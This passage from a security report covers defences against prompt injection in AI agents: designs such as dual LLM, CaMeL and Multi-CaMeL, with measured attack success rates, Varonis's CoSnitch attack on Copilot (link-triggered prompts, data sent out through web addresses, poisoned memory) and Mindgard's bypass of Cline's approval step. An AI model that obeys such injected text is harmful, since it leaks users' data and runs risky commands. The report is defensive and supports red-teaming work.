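### Separating untrusted text from the power to act

A more general solution would make it impossible for untrusted text, including any hidden instructions, to cause harmful actions after an agent reads it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose this principle and describe six designs that follow it to different degrees.

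| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map and reduce | Isolated models each read one document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make its own document produce a wrong answer |
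| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Change a value that the planning model passes on without seeing it |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools, and other models process the text | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the earlier step, such as a database search |

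The safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a coding assistant is a form of dual LLM. A model without tools reads outside documentation and converts it into a strict list of functions, with a limit such as 30 characters on each name. This conversion is likely to remove any injected instruction, but it also removes the explanations and examples, which are often what a developer needs most. The researchers discuss such drawbacks but don't measure them.

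Google DeepMind's CaMeL extends Willison's dual LLM design and fixes a weakness that he explains with an example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in some meeting notes. In the original design, the planning model never reads the notes, so an attacker can't add steps to the plan. But text in the notes can trick the reading model into returning the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the assistant will send the document there.

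CaMeL's planning model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks this record and allows or denies the call (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The policy for email might allow only trusted recipients. Since the address came from the notes, the software would stop and ask the user.

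Because CaMeL checks each call as it happens, a long task can fail at the last step and waste all the earlier work. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before anything runs. If some path through the plan would break a rule, the software reports that path to the model, which can then revise the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured how well CaMeL works when several agents share a job. One agent took the request and passed parts of it to specialist agents in areas such as email, banking and travel. For each model and setting, they ran 949 tasks with an attack hidden in the data. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

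| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

When each agent ran CaMeL, every successful attack involved one agent copying text from an outside source into its instructions for another agent, which treated them as a trusted request. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension, sends data between agents separately from instructions and doesn't allow tool output in the instructions.

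GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks than those tested might succeed. The result is still relevant to an operator deciding whether CaMeL's protection is worth completing fewer tasks. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks without attacks, CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the strongest two.

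Neither test covered programming, where the drawbacks could be greater. A CaMeL agent writes its program before it sees any results, and the researchers had to describe the format of each tool's output in advance. A coding assistant often can't plan a repair until it has read the error message.

CaMeL also wouldn't stop anyone from questioning an assistant, because it trusts what the user types. In the CoSnitch attack, the text in the link reached Copilot as the user's own message, so a planning model would probably have written a plan that followed the attacker's instructions. A policy on where mail may go could still have blocked the theft. The experiments by Peters-Gill and colleagues used no such policies, so their results measure only how well the separation works.

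### Publishing the prompt

Some vendors publish their prompts. Willison (2024) reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* that Anthropic had promised to keep its published chat prompts up to date. A company that expects strangers to read its prompt has a good reason not to put a key in it. Publishing the prompt also lets users check what the company has told the assistant to do.

Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with web search on, use unpublished versions. Updates to the prompts don't apply to the API, which developers use to run the models in their own products. An extracted prompt that differs from the published one may therefore be a real but unpublished version.

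Publishing a prompt doesn't make a product secure. Cline's prompt was already public when Mindgard found that text in a project could get commands past Cline's approval step. But outsiders could read the approval rule and object to it, and there was no secret prompt for the assistant to reveal.

### Microsoft's fix and Varonis's advice

Varonis doesn't say what Microsoft's patches for CoSnitch changed. If someone tried the old link today and nothing happened, they couldn't tell whether Microsoft had deleted the parameter or only disabled it. The difference matters because, according to Copilot, Microsoft had disabled it once before. Even if Microsoft deleted the parameter, Copilot might still be able to put private data in a web address, and a web page might still be able to change Copilot's memory.

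Varonis advises organisations to review the apps connected to Copilot, treat Copilot as an insider with broad access, be wary of outside links that open AI tools, and check whether their monitoring would detect unusual behaviour. Its researcher Lior Adar told Alger that organisations should first find out which AI tools employees use, with or without permission. That is sensible for Copilot Personal, since an employer may not know that someone has connected a work account to it.

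Disconnecting unused apps is the most useful recommendation. It limits what an attacker can take, whatever the method, and it doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. Monitoring outgoing requests is less promising, since Varonis itself says they look normal. A company could instead look for unusual reading of mail or files, if the connected service records it.

Some of Varonis's advice to users wouldn't have stopped CoSnitch. Varonis tells them to read a prompt that a link has filled in before it runs, but the undocumented parameter ran the prompt as soon as the page loaded. It also tells them to close the session if Copilot does something unexpected, but the attack continued after the victim closed the tab. Being cautious about opening such links would have helped.

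The recommendations don't include checking Copilot's memory, even though Varonis says a planted note stays there until the user deletes it. Anyone worried about the third flaw can look through the memory settings and remove notes they don't recognise.

### Questioning an assistant before release

A company can use Varonis's method on its own assistant before release and check the assistant's answers against the code. Testers start with a list of things the product must never do, such as run a risky command without approval. They ask the assistant why each one is impossible and turn every reason into another question. They write down any claim an engineer could check, such as the name of a setting or a safeguard that supposedly runs first.

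The testers should repeat the questions in new conversations, because an assistant may mention a feature in one but not another. They should also give it the same tools and documents customers' assistants will have, since its answers may come from those.

Suppose a coding assistant tells the testers that an option called "fast mode" used to skip approval, but that the company disabled it last spring. An engineer searches the code for the option. If it isn't there, the assistant may have invented it or be describing an old version, and the company can correct any outdated document that the assistant relied on. If the option is still there, the engineer tries to turn it on through a link, a settings file and a project file, using a test account with worthless data. If any of these works, the company has found a flaw, but it should delete the option even if none of them does.

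The engineer should also find out where the assistant got the information. If it came from an internal document, customers' assistants may be able to read the rest of that document.

Questioning can't replace a review of the code, because the assistant may lack information about a dangerous feature or wrongly describe it as safe. Engineers should also list every link parameter, tool and setting that the code accepts and test each one. Comparing their list with the assistant's answers can reveal working features that they missed, perhaps because another team runs that part of the product. The company should repeat both checks after major updates, since a new model may describe the product differently and new code may reopen an old attack route.
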